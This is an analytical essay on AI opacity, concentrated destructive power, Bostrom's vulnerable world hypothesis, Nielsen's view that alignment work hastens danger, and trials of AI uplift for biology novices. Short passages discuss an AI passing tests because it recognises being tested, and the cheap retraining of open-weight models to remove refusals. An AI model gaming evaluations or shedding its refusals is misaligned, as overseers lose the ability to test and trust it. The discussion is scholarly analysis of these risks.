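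Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh give two arguments for holding algorithms to a stricter standard of transparency than people. The first uses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent a wrong signal about the angle of the aircraft, and automatic software pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would not have helped them. The second argument is that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. Engineers can often examine and change an algorithm's design, but nobody can do this with a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we should normally demand more transparency from algorithms.

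The best reply is that people wrote the aircraft's software, and other people could read it. The example shows that a design-level explanation is valuable when available, but there often isn't one for a neural network. If researchers cannot provide one with reasonable effort, the premise about feasibility fails.

The second argument is about exactly these systems. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that recognises dogs from the colours of 1,200 pixels, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀. Its decision might depend on an internal quantity such as

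x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

which corresponds to no belief that a person could have about dogs. An explanation in terms of beliefs is then unavailable. A second program might produce an approximate one, but nobody could check whether it was faithful to the network's actual processing. People would have to rely on whatever they can learn about the design.

How far this applies to a real model is an empirical question. Some of the patterns researchers have found inside language models match everyday concepts, as the Texas pattern does, but others do not. Researchers may therefore be able to explain only some of a real network's decisions in terms of beliefs.

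Hill attacks the second premise instead. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI and people are equally transparent, but says that what matters is what happens in the part we cannot see. Human opacity is "stable and uniform" because human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, whereas AI opacity is "unstable and diverse" because developers train different systems quickly, on different data and for different purposes. A bank does not know how a cashier's brain works, but it does not need to check whether he would burn down the building to shorten the queue. Hill's own example is the fear that an AI system might carry out an instruction in a strange way that destroys humanity. No human would turn the universe into paper clips to follow an order. Even if an AI system could give reasons as plausible as a person's, it would not necessarily be as safe, and those reasons could hide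 the danger.

This seems to me the best argument in the debate, but it depends on two assumptions that Hill does not establish. The first is that the hidden processes in humans are "safe", yet people have planned mass killings. The second is that AI might make very strange decisions, an idea he acknowledges taking from writers who already believe it. But language models learn largely from human writing and may have picked up many human habits of thought. Hill can still say that we have long experience of how people go wrong, while a newly trained system may fail in ways nobody has seen.

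### Secrets and shared ignorance

Organisations are opaque too, but usually because they keep secrets. After the Castle Bravo nuclear test, the American government knew far more about it than the islanders did. Much of this information eventually came out. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* presents official films of the explosion and documents from a Department of Energy database, State Department files and a historian's reconstruction of a second database that had vanished. Outsiders could eventually learn the facts because people in the government had known and recorded them.

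Nobody at an AI company has written down why a model's weights produce a particular answer, so an outsider with a court order could not find out by reading the company's files. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* argues that full disclosure would bring only limited gains in accountability for automated decisions in general, because sophisticated algorithms are usually "inherently opaque". Disclosure could still show what data a company used, which warnings it received and what its tests found.

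Large organisations do have some ignorance of the second sort. A bank may lose a billion dollars without any employee understanding how. But an investigator can interview the traders, risk managers and auditors, each of whom knows part of the story, and put the parts together, though some may lie or misremember. Researchers can't interview the neurons in a network, so they have to work out each neuron's role by experiment.

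### What is peculiar to AI

Developers can copy an AI system widely, and any hidden flaw is copied with it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each employ a different doctor, and each doctor independently has a 1 per cent chance of having some dangerous blind spot. About ten hospitals will be affected. If all 1,000 use the same model, and it has a 1 per cent chance of such a blind spot, the average is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. This is a serious difference in degree but hardly one in kind, because viruses also copy themselves and, as Zerilli and his co-authors point out, a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country. Copying also makes AI easier to study in one respect, since a researcher can give the same model the same case a thousand times with small changes, which is impossible with a judge.

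Change between versions is also a matter of degree. Aspirin is the same substance in every packet, so old trials remain informative, whereas a developer can retrain a model, and last month's tests may then be a poor guide to its behaviour. But influenza viruses change too, so vaccine makers have to keep updating their vaccines.

A more basic difference between an AI system and bombs, drugs or viruses is that the AI system can act on its own. A virus spreads without anyone's orders, but it does not choose among means to an end, and it cannot recognise an experiment. An AI system that can do both may pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. This undermines testing, the method that makes other opaque things safe to use. People pose the same problem, since they also behave better when they think someone is watching.

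To predict what people will do, however, we can draw on a shared psychology and thousands of years of experience. AI systems lack that common background, or share only what they have learned of it from human writing. Bombs and viruses lack it too, but we don't need it to predict what they will do. Its absence matters for a system that pursues goals and responds to being examined.

I think this combination is peculiar to AI. The nearest precedent is an animal such as a guard dog, which acts on its own, has an opaque brain and is not human. But people have lived with dogs for thousands of years, and a dog cannot write software or offer a convincing false explanation of what it did. The claim of novelty therefore holds only for AI systems that can plan, act and recognise when someone is testing them. A neural network that only reads X-rays is opaque in much the same way as lithium was when doctors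 prescribed it without knowing how it worked.

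## What it means for a few people to hold destructive power

Nielsen's worry about AI depends on the word "power", which is as vague as "opaque". A virologist with a grudge, a president who can order a nuclear strike and a general who plans a coup could all do great harm, but they hold different kinds of power and different things might stop them.

Whether someone deliberately causes a catastrophe depends on four things:

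- *Capability* is the knowledge and practical skill to do it. The virologist needs this herself, whereas the president relies on people who build and launch the missiles.
- *Access* is a hold on the necessary materials, equipment or authority. A physicist who knows how a bomb works still has no plutonium.
- *Intent* is the wish to cause the harm, or a willingness to accept it for the sake of something else.
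- *Checks* are whatever could stop the person, such as a lock, a suspicious colleague, an army that refuses orders or the fear of retaliation.

Destructive power consists of capability, access and freedom from checks. Intent determines whether people use that power on purpose, but they can also cause destruction by accident, without any intent. A president may be able to destroy a hundred cities but have no wish to do so, while a cult that wants mass death may lack the means.

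These factors multiply. To use invented figures, suppose that one in 10,000 people with some training in biology wants to cause a mass killing in a given year. If one in ten of those has the skill, one in ten of the skilled can get the materials, and one in ten of the remainder escapes the police, then a person with that training has a one in 10 million chance of carrying out an attack that year. Some people fear that AI will supply skill and materials to everyone, which in this example would raise the chance a hundredfold without making anyone more malicious.

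### Three situations

People who warn about "a few people with destructive power" may have quite different situations in mind.

In one case, a few people control an extremely destructive weapon. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and their leaders get all the skill and equipment they need from large organisations. The danger then depends on what those leaders want, what incentives they face and how good their information is.

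In another case, a great many people could each cause a disaster, as would happen if engineered pathogens became cheap and easy to make. This case is easy to confuse with the nuclear one because a few people would still carry out each attack. But the power would be spread so widely that the character of the typical holder would hardly matter, since the most reckless one could do the damage.

A few people may also gain the power to dominate everyone else, for example by seizing a state. They might kill relatively few people, and the harm would depend on how completely and how long they ruled. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse to obey. A group that could replace them with obedient AI systems would escape this check.

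Measures that reduce one danger can increase another. If one state owned all nuclear weapons, there could be no nuclear war between states, but nobody could resist that state. Close surveillance of every laboratory might prevent a homemade pandemic, but it would also help a dictator.

### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose N people or states hold a weapon, each has a probability p of using it in a given year, and none of them influences the others. Each holder refrains with probability 1 − p, so all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one uses the weapon is therefore

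1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten people hold the weapon and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of using it in a given year, the chance of an attack that year is about 1 per cent. If a million people hold it and each has a 0.00001 per cent chance, the one in 10 million from the earlier example, the chance of an attack is about 9.5 per cent. The larger group is more than nine times as likely to produce an attack, even though each member is 10,000 times less likely to use the weapon. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one attack rises to about 39 per cent for the ten and over 99 per cent for the million.

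The formula counts attacks but not the deaths from each one. If an attack by a state killed 100 million people and an attack by an individual killed 1 million, the ten states would cause an average of 1 million deaths a year, and the million individuals would cause 100,000. By that measure the ten states are the greater danger, although an attack by them is less likely.

Nobody knows the value of p, and history limits it only loosely. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. Even if the yearly chance of use had been 3.6 per cent, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of going 81 years without use, so a risk of that size would be surprising but not absurd.

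### When holders influence one another

Nuclear states watch each other constantly and may all react to the same crisis, so they do not act independently. In the extreme case, ten leaders who each have a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking in a given year would always attack together or not at all. The yearly chance of at least one attack would then be 0.1 per cent, a tenth of what the formula gives, but any attack would involve all ten.

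Fear can also feed on itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines a Cold War in which either superpower could have destroyed the other's weapons by striking first. Each would then have had a reason to attack simply because the other might. Suppose each of two states has a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking for its own reasons, and adds to this some fraction b of the chance that the other will attack. If both end up with the same probability p, then

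p = 0.1% + b · p, so p = 0.1% / (1 − b)

The value of p is 0.2 per cent when b is one half and 1 per cent when b is nine-tenths. The second figure is ten times what the states' own reasons would produce, even though neither state's aims have become more aggressive.

Influence can also make attacks less likely. By the mid-1960s, enough of each superpower's weapons, especially those on submarines, would have survived an attack that the attacker could expect devastating retaliation. According to Bostrom, many nuclear strategists think this made the Cold War more stable.

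Individuals may imitate one another. Bostrom thinks an attack that destroyed a city would give people everywhere the idea of doing the same. If the first attack by one of the million holders raised each holder's yearly chance of attacking tenfold, the probability of at least one attack in the following year would be 63 per cent.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, for beneficial technologies, and some are grey, for harmful or mixed ones. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this more to luck than to wisdom, and points out that people cannot uninvent a technology.

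Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could have begged his colleagues not to publish, but explaining why would have spread the secret. A government could have closed physics departments, but physicists would have tried to guess the reason. It could have confiscated glass, but fragments would have remained everywhere. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed even if governments had policed harshly.

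The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises this story. It holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Governments cannot watch people closely enough to stop individuals and small groups reliably from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
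- States have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the roughly 8 billion people alive is 1.2 billion, so a disaster could kill a hundred million people and still not meet this definition.

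Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type 1, mass destruction is so easy that the few people who want to cause it are likely to succeed. The harder an attack is, the more damage it must do to qualify as Type 1. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, one success would be enough to devastate civilization.

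In Bostrom's Type 2a, powerful actors have an incentive to cause destruction, as they would have in a Cold War where a first strike was safe for the attacker. In Type 2b, a great many ordinary people have an incentive to do slightly harmful things that together cause devastation, as could happen if the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is.

In Type 0, people who mean no harm cause a disaster because they do not know about a technology's hidden danger. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test confirmed this in 1945. But nuclear scientists later badly miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo test because they overlooked the role of lithium-7. If the atmosphere had been able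 to ignite and scientists had overlooked that too, a nuclear test would have killed everyone, even though nobody intended harm.

This type is important to the dispute about AI because it shows that an argument that a technology is dangerous need not depend on dangerous people. Bostrom defines it narrowly. Suppose the physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom classifies such a disaster as closer to Type 2a, since rivalry would have driven them to take a known risk. People who don't suspect a danger need better knowledge, but those who suspect it and feel unable to stop also need an agreement with their rivals.

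Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help much against Type 1. Suppose one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which is about 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a new weapon would take one willing attacker, ten or thousands. If the number is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), there are about 3.9 such ranges between 1 and 8,000. Halving the residual to 4,000 prevents devastation only if the required number lies between 4,000 and 8,000, which is 0.3 of a range. Halving it would thus remove about 8 per cent of the risk, in line with Bostrom's own rough figure of 5 or 10 per cent.

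He concludes that a general defence against Type 1 would require governments to monitor everyone closely enough to stop an attack while it is still being prepared, and that the two versions of Type 2 would require effective global governance. He says little about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, but they are severe. A government with such powers would be well placed to dominate its citizens permanently.

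Nielsen (2023) calls the paper important, but Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball. He thinks only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. His evidence consists largely of thought experiments and near misses. These show that physics, rather than anyone's choice, made the bomb hard to build, but they cannot show how likely the next invention is to be easier.

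### Nuclear arsenals and the authority to use them

Nuclear weapons are the clearest real example of vast destructive power held by a few. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the nine nuclear states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all Russian or American.

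Nuclear arsenals are very unequal in size. SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026) lists about 5,420 warheads for Russia, 5,042 for the United States, 620 for China and 60 for North Korea. The world total has fallen by more than four-fifths since its peak of about 70,000 in 1986, but it now falls only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025. Outsiders are also getting less information about these weapons, because New START, the last treaty under which the two countries declared their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

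In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may consult military leaders but does not need their agreement or that of Congress, and neither can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in half that time. Some analysts estimate that a president who wanted to respond before the missiles landed would have less than ten minutes to decide.

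Nobody designed this arrangement from the start. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of American launch authority, President Harry Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, the director of the bomb project, drafted the order, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. The order did not cite the president's approval. Knight-Boyle thinks this exclusion probably helped persuade Truman to take control of nuclear weapons in August 1945. A 1948 policy made the president's authority explicit, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024.

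The Council on Foreign Relations notes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that giving one person, the president, authority over nuclear weapons was partly a safeguard against rogue commanders and mistakes in missile silos, submarines and bombers. But it does nothing to prevent an unwise first strike by the president, which is now reformers' main concern. The system is also vulnerable to human accidents. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card that held his nuclear codes, and the FBI later recovered it from the rubbish.

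Japanese cities were destroyed in 1945 because American officials intended to destroy them and had the means. Intent probably also explains most of the peace since then, because leaders with working nuclear weapons and few legal obstacles have preferred not to use them, partly for fear of retaliation. But historians disagree about how much luck also contributed, because there was a series of errors during that time.

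### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when tension between the superpowers was high, a Soviet satellite signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Four more warnings followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the centre near Moscow that had to judge whether the warnings were real.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest a likely cause. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight. That night the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana were almost exactly in line. Clouds above most of the atmosphere could have reflected sunlight into the sensors, where it would have looked like the hot gas of a rocket. As different clouds caught the light, the system counted more launches.

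Petrov could not have worked this out in the time he had. He reasoned about people instead, and decided that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The warning system was also new and unreliable, which suggested a false alarm. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was one in 100,000, and the satellites raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Even if they never missed a real attack, about 99 alarms in 100 would be false.

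The popular claim that Petrov saved the world is probably too strong. His centre passed its judgement to higher commands, which could have rejected the alarm themselves, and the Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to retaliate after warheads had landed. Forden and colleagues say the launch arrangements of the time are unclear. Still, Petrov did not know what his superiors would do if he confirmed the attack.

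This danger arose when reflected sunlight set off a false alarm, and it ended because of sound judgement. Nobody in the Soviet command wanted to start a war by mistake. The weapons made the error potentially catastrophic, and it was harder to correct because the operators could not see why the computer had raised the alarm. The Soviet Union apparently later added a satellite with a different viewing angle, so that sunlight could not cause false readings in both satellites at once.

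### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest known. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. The convention had no inspections, so other governments that suspected a violation struggled to prove it.

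In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

The Soviet state had the skill, the materials and freedom from outside checks, yet there is no confirmed case of it using biological weapons in a war. That was its leaders' choice, perhaps because they feared retaliation or because a contagious disease could have reached their own people. The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk was the result of an error. People inside the programme knew that the facility there handled anthrax, but secrecy kept the public from knowing.

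### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in the 1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult had about two dozen properties in the country and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse that only his followers would survive. After the cult's humiliating defeat in the 1990 elections, he decided to hasten the apocalypse.

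The cult is best known for releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The attack killed 12 people and injured over 5,000, according to *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2021), a set of reading notes on an older article. It was a terrible crime, but very far from an apocalypse.

Its biological weapons apparently harmed nobody. Members sprayed large quantities of material near the parliament, the imperial palace and American naval bases without the authorities noticing. Some members accidentally exposed themselves and did not fall ill. The head of the programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary who led a study based on interviews with cult members, said such work requires a "hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism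 Threat* (2011).

The biological attacks therefore failed for lack of skill. The cult clearly had the intent, and the checks on it were weak. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

This is less reassuring if the cult lacked skill for reasons that other groups might not share. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* blames fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Members bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium, and some visited Nikola Tesla's archive to look for an earthquake machine. A more sensible group might do better, and Bleek warns against drawing firm conclusions from one very odd case.

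But he also argues that the cult would probably have failed even without its worst mistake, because it would still have faced several other obstacles. If a group has to overcome five obstacles and has a 20 per cent chance at each, its overall chance of success is about 0.03 per cent. Help that doubled its chance at every obstacle would multiply its overall chance by 32, to about 1 per cent, while the same help with only one obstacle would double it.

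## The argument that human power is the real danger

Aum Shinrikyo wanted an apocalypse, had plenty of money and faced few checks, but its members lacked skill. People who see human power as the main danger of AI fear that it will supply such skill, to governments as well as to cults. Their argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can cause a catastrophe without destructive power.
2. AI increases destructive power and makes it cheaper to obtain.
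3. Some of the people who gain this power will use it to destroy, or will misjudge it.
4. All of this would still be true if people fully understood the AI and it did exactly what its users wanted.
5. Therefore, understanding AI leaves the main danger in place.

AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* collects several versions of the idea that AI will give more people access to terrible tools. In one, AI speeds up the discovery of dangerous technologies, so people have less time to prepare for them. In another, AI removes a check that people seldom notice. Large projects have always needed many workers, which makes it hard to carry out a project that would horrify most of them. Suppose a plot needs 50 specialists and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it to the police. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If AI does the work of 45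 of them, the chance rises to 59 per cent. AI Impacts also gives the obvious objection that the argument doesn't establish how large the effect is.

### A readable and obedient machine

Suppose one group owns an AI system far more capable than any human scientist. The owners can read and correctly understand every step of its reasoning. The system has no aims of its own and carries out their instructions exactly as they meant them, so it is neither opaque nor misaligned.

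If the owners of an AI system want to kill many people, they can tell it to design a weapon. Being able to read its reasoning helps them find mistakes in the design, which makes the attack more likely to succeed. If they want to rule, the system can replace the officials and police who might have disobeyed them. Owners with decent aims can still make a terrible mistake. For example, they might build a weapon only to deter a rival and frighten the rival into attacking first. If a thief copies the system, the copy will follow the thief's instructions.

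The example shows that a system can be perfectly understood and obedient without being safe. But it depends on the assumptions that only the owners can read the system and that the system obeys every order. An outside inspector with the same access might notice the order for a weapon in time to stop it, and many developers want to build systems that refuse some orders.

### Nielsen's argument

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) writes that many people worry about AI as a successor species, but that even "purely as a tool" a superintelligence would enormously amplify human power. He reasons that deep knowledge of nature has both good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics and relativity contributed to modern medicine, materials and computing, but also to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that anyone could have had only the benefits.

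The 2025 essay develops this argument through a dispute with a sceptic. In its example, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to help cause a pandemic. The sceptic says developers will train their systems to refuse. Nielsen answers that armies, some open-source groups and people who value truth above caution will want systems without such limits. He adds that these systems will be easier to build, because "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, while people have to keep negotiating what a system should refuse to reveal.

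A model's refusals are also easy to remove. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues, who found that for a few hundred dollars they could retrain an open-weight model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen's 2023 notes compare an elaborate safety scheme to a soup with 123 ingredients that is poisonous if the cook gets any one wrong. A cook who measured each ingredient correctly 99.9 per cent of the time would still poison about one pot in nine.

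Nielsen thinks the sceptic's best reply is that humanity will deal with problems as they appear, as it always has. Governments can control laboratory equipment, companies can screen orders for genetic material, and the police can watch suspicious groups. Nielsen expects this to work well for a while, but he fears a sudden advance that leaves institutions no time to adapt. Even people with scientific training can fail to foresee such an advance. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

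Defence may also cost far more than attack. Anyone can start a fire for free, yet the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires. Nielsen hopes that no technology is both as easy to use as fire and far more destructive. He calls a cheap and easy way to end humanity a "recipe for ruin". This is a more extreme version of Bostrom's black ball, which could be expensive.

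Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin. Nielsen's candidates include mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of molecules that are mirror images of the usual ones. Some scientists believe immune systems would not recognise them and that they could spread unchecked. Researchers who had been working towards them recently published a warning and gave up the work. This case supports Nielsen's belief that nature may contain such recipes, but it also supports the sceptic, because the researchers acted on the danger before anyone had built the organism.

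Nielsen thinks too much talk of machines escaping control has led people into two errors. Some find the idea implausible and conclude that AI poses no great danger, while others take it seriously and work on alignment, which speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

### Whether alignment work speeds up the danger

Nielsen's main evidence is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of post-training that uses human ratings. Users had easily made an earlier chatbot, Microsoft's Tay, say terrible things. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, and it became one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history. Enormous investment in AI followed. In the 2023 notes, Nielsen compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so reliable control is part of what makes an arsenal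 possible.

In 2023 Nielsen was torn about alignment work. Researchers learn most from practical work on real systems, which may be the only way to make AI safe but may also hasten a disaster. He called this the "alignment dilemma". His June 2025 postscript is much firmer. In it he accuses his critics of an "AI control fallacy", the mistake of thinking that people who control a superintelligence are therefore safe from it. He compares alignment to arm strength, which a swimmer needs to reach the Olympics, but a swimmer who trains nothing else will end up slower. He writes that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, and that he has never so desperately hoped to be wrong.

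This is why he refuses to be classified as someone who worries about misuse. A company that learns to control its system has a more attractive product, which draws in more money and more competitors. Some of these competitors will be malicious and others careless, so the technique that controlled the first system may lead to later systems that people misuse or that escape. In a footnote, he concedes that the label is "in some sense literally true" but says it misses how closely the two dangers are connected.

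The history of RLHF shows that an alignment technique helped to sell a product, but not how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive as a result. Companies badly wanted usable chatbots and might soon have found another way to make them. Nielsen himself believes that companies will pay for alignment work in any case. If he is right, a researcher who takes or turns down such a job barely changes how fast AI advances. His accusation applies better to the people who invent a technique than to the many who later use it.

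Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at the Astera Institute, raises a different objection. He argues that if AI leads to a singleton, a single system or organisation that dominates the world, what happens to everyone depends on its aims, so alignment is the goal after all. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and one that companies will fund. He also thinks alignment work has brought a singleton closer in time but made one less likely.

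This answer concerns who should do the work and does not rebut Byrnes's main point. Nielsen expects that aligned systems will lead to unaligned ones because other people will copy the ideas behind them. A singleton could prevent the copying, and its aims would then matter more than anything else. Even if Nielsen is right that control does not settle whether AI is dangerous, whether people can control a superintelligence matters a great deal to how they should respond. If they can, governments might agree on who may build one and under what rules, but if they can't, any agreement that allowed anyone to build one would be a mistake.

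### The view that AI is only a tool

Some people agree that humans will decide how AI is used and find this reassuring. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, expects AI systems to remain under our control. Nielsen asks which people "our" refers to.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend this argument more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades because businesses and governments needed time to reorganise around them. They think people can keep control of AI throughout. They also doubt that training a model to refuse harmful requests can do much to prevent misuse, because the model rarely knows what a user will do with its answer. For example, a salesman and a fraudster may ask for the same persuasive email. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen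 defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters, and they warn that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power in them.

Nielsen could accept much of this. He objects to the tool view because of how much power AI could give people and how quickly. A hydrogen bomb is also a tool, so calling AI a tool is reassuring only if its powers will grow slowly or defences will keep up with them. Many AI researchers are not confident of that. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a 2023 survey in which 73 per cent of respondents had substantial or extreme concern that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. The survey could not show whether respondents thought this was likely or were concerned only because the harm would be so great.

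### Whether AI helps novices in biology

Researchers can test the claim that AI makes destruction easier more directly than any other part of the argument. They have tested it mainly with beginners in biology, and the results on computer-based tasks were very different from those in the laboratory.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some could use language models and the internet, and others only the internet. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts without AI on four of the eight sets of tasks, and the novices with AI beat them on three, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The language models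 often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the companies' filters for dangerous requests were off.

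The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

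The interval is so wide because so few people succeeded. If two more people in the AI group had completed the tasks, that group would have come out ahead. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing this result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Given the rate they saw, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

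Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent managed to grow the cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, though luck could explain the gap. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it makes a very large effect on beginners in mid-2025 look unlikely.

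Specialists and skilled forecasters in a companion study had expected more, predicting that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the other group would complete the core tasks. METR (2026) reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk. METR measures what AI systems can do, and one of its researchers helped to lead the trial.

The obvious explanation is that laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a task or watching someone else do it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI helps with planning but leaves the physical work difficult, and that this work includes many steps that must all succeed.

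But the models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and another colleague later studied the participants' conversations. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, found frequent errors of this kind. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. This makes the trial less reassuring. If beginners failed partly because the models misled them, newer models may help them more, although only another laboratory trial could show whether they do.

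Tacit knowledge may also be a weaker barrier than it looks. More than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn against relying on inexperience as a security strategy, because some misuse would need only basic laboratory skills.

Current systems have clear limits. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so the weakness may not last. The test is small and comes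 from a company that works in this field.

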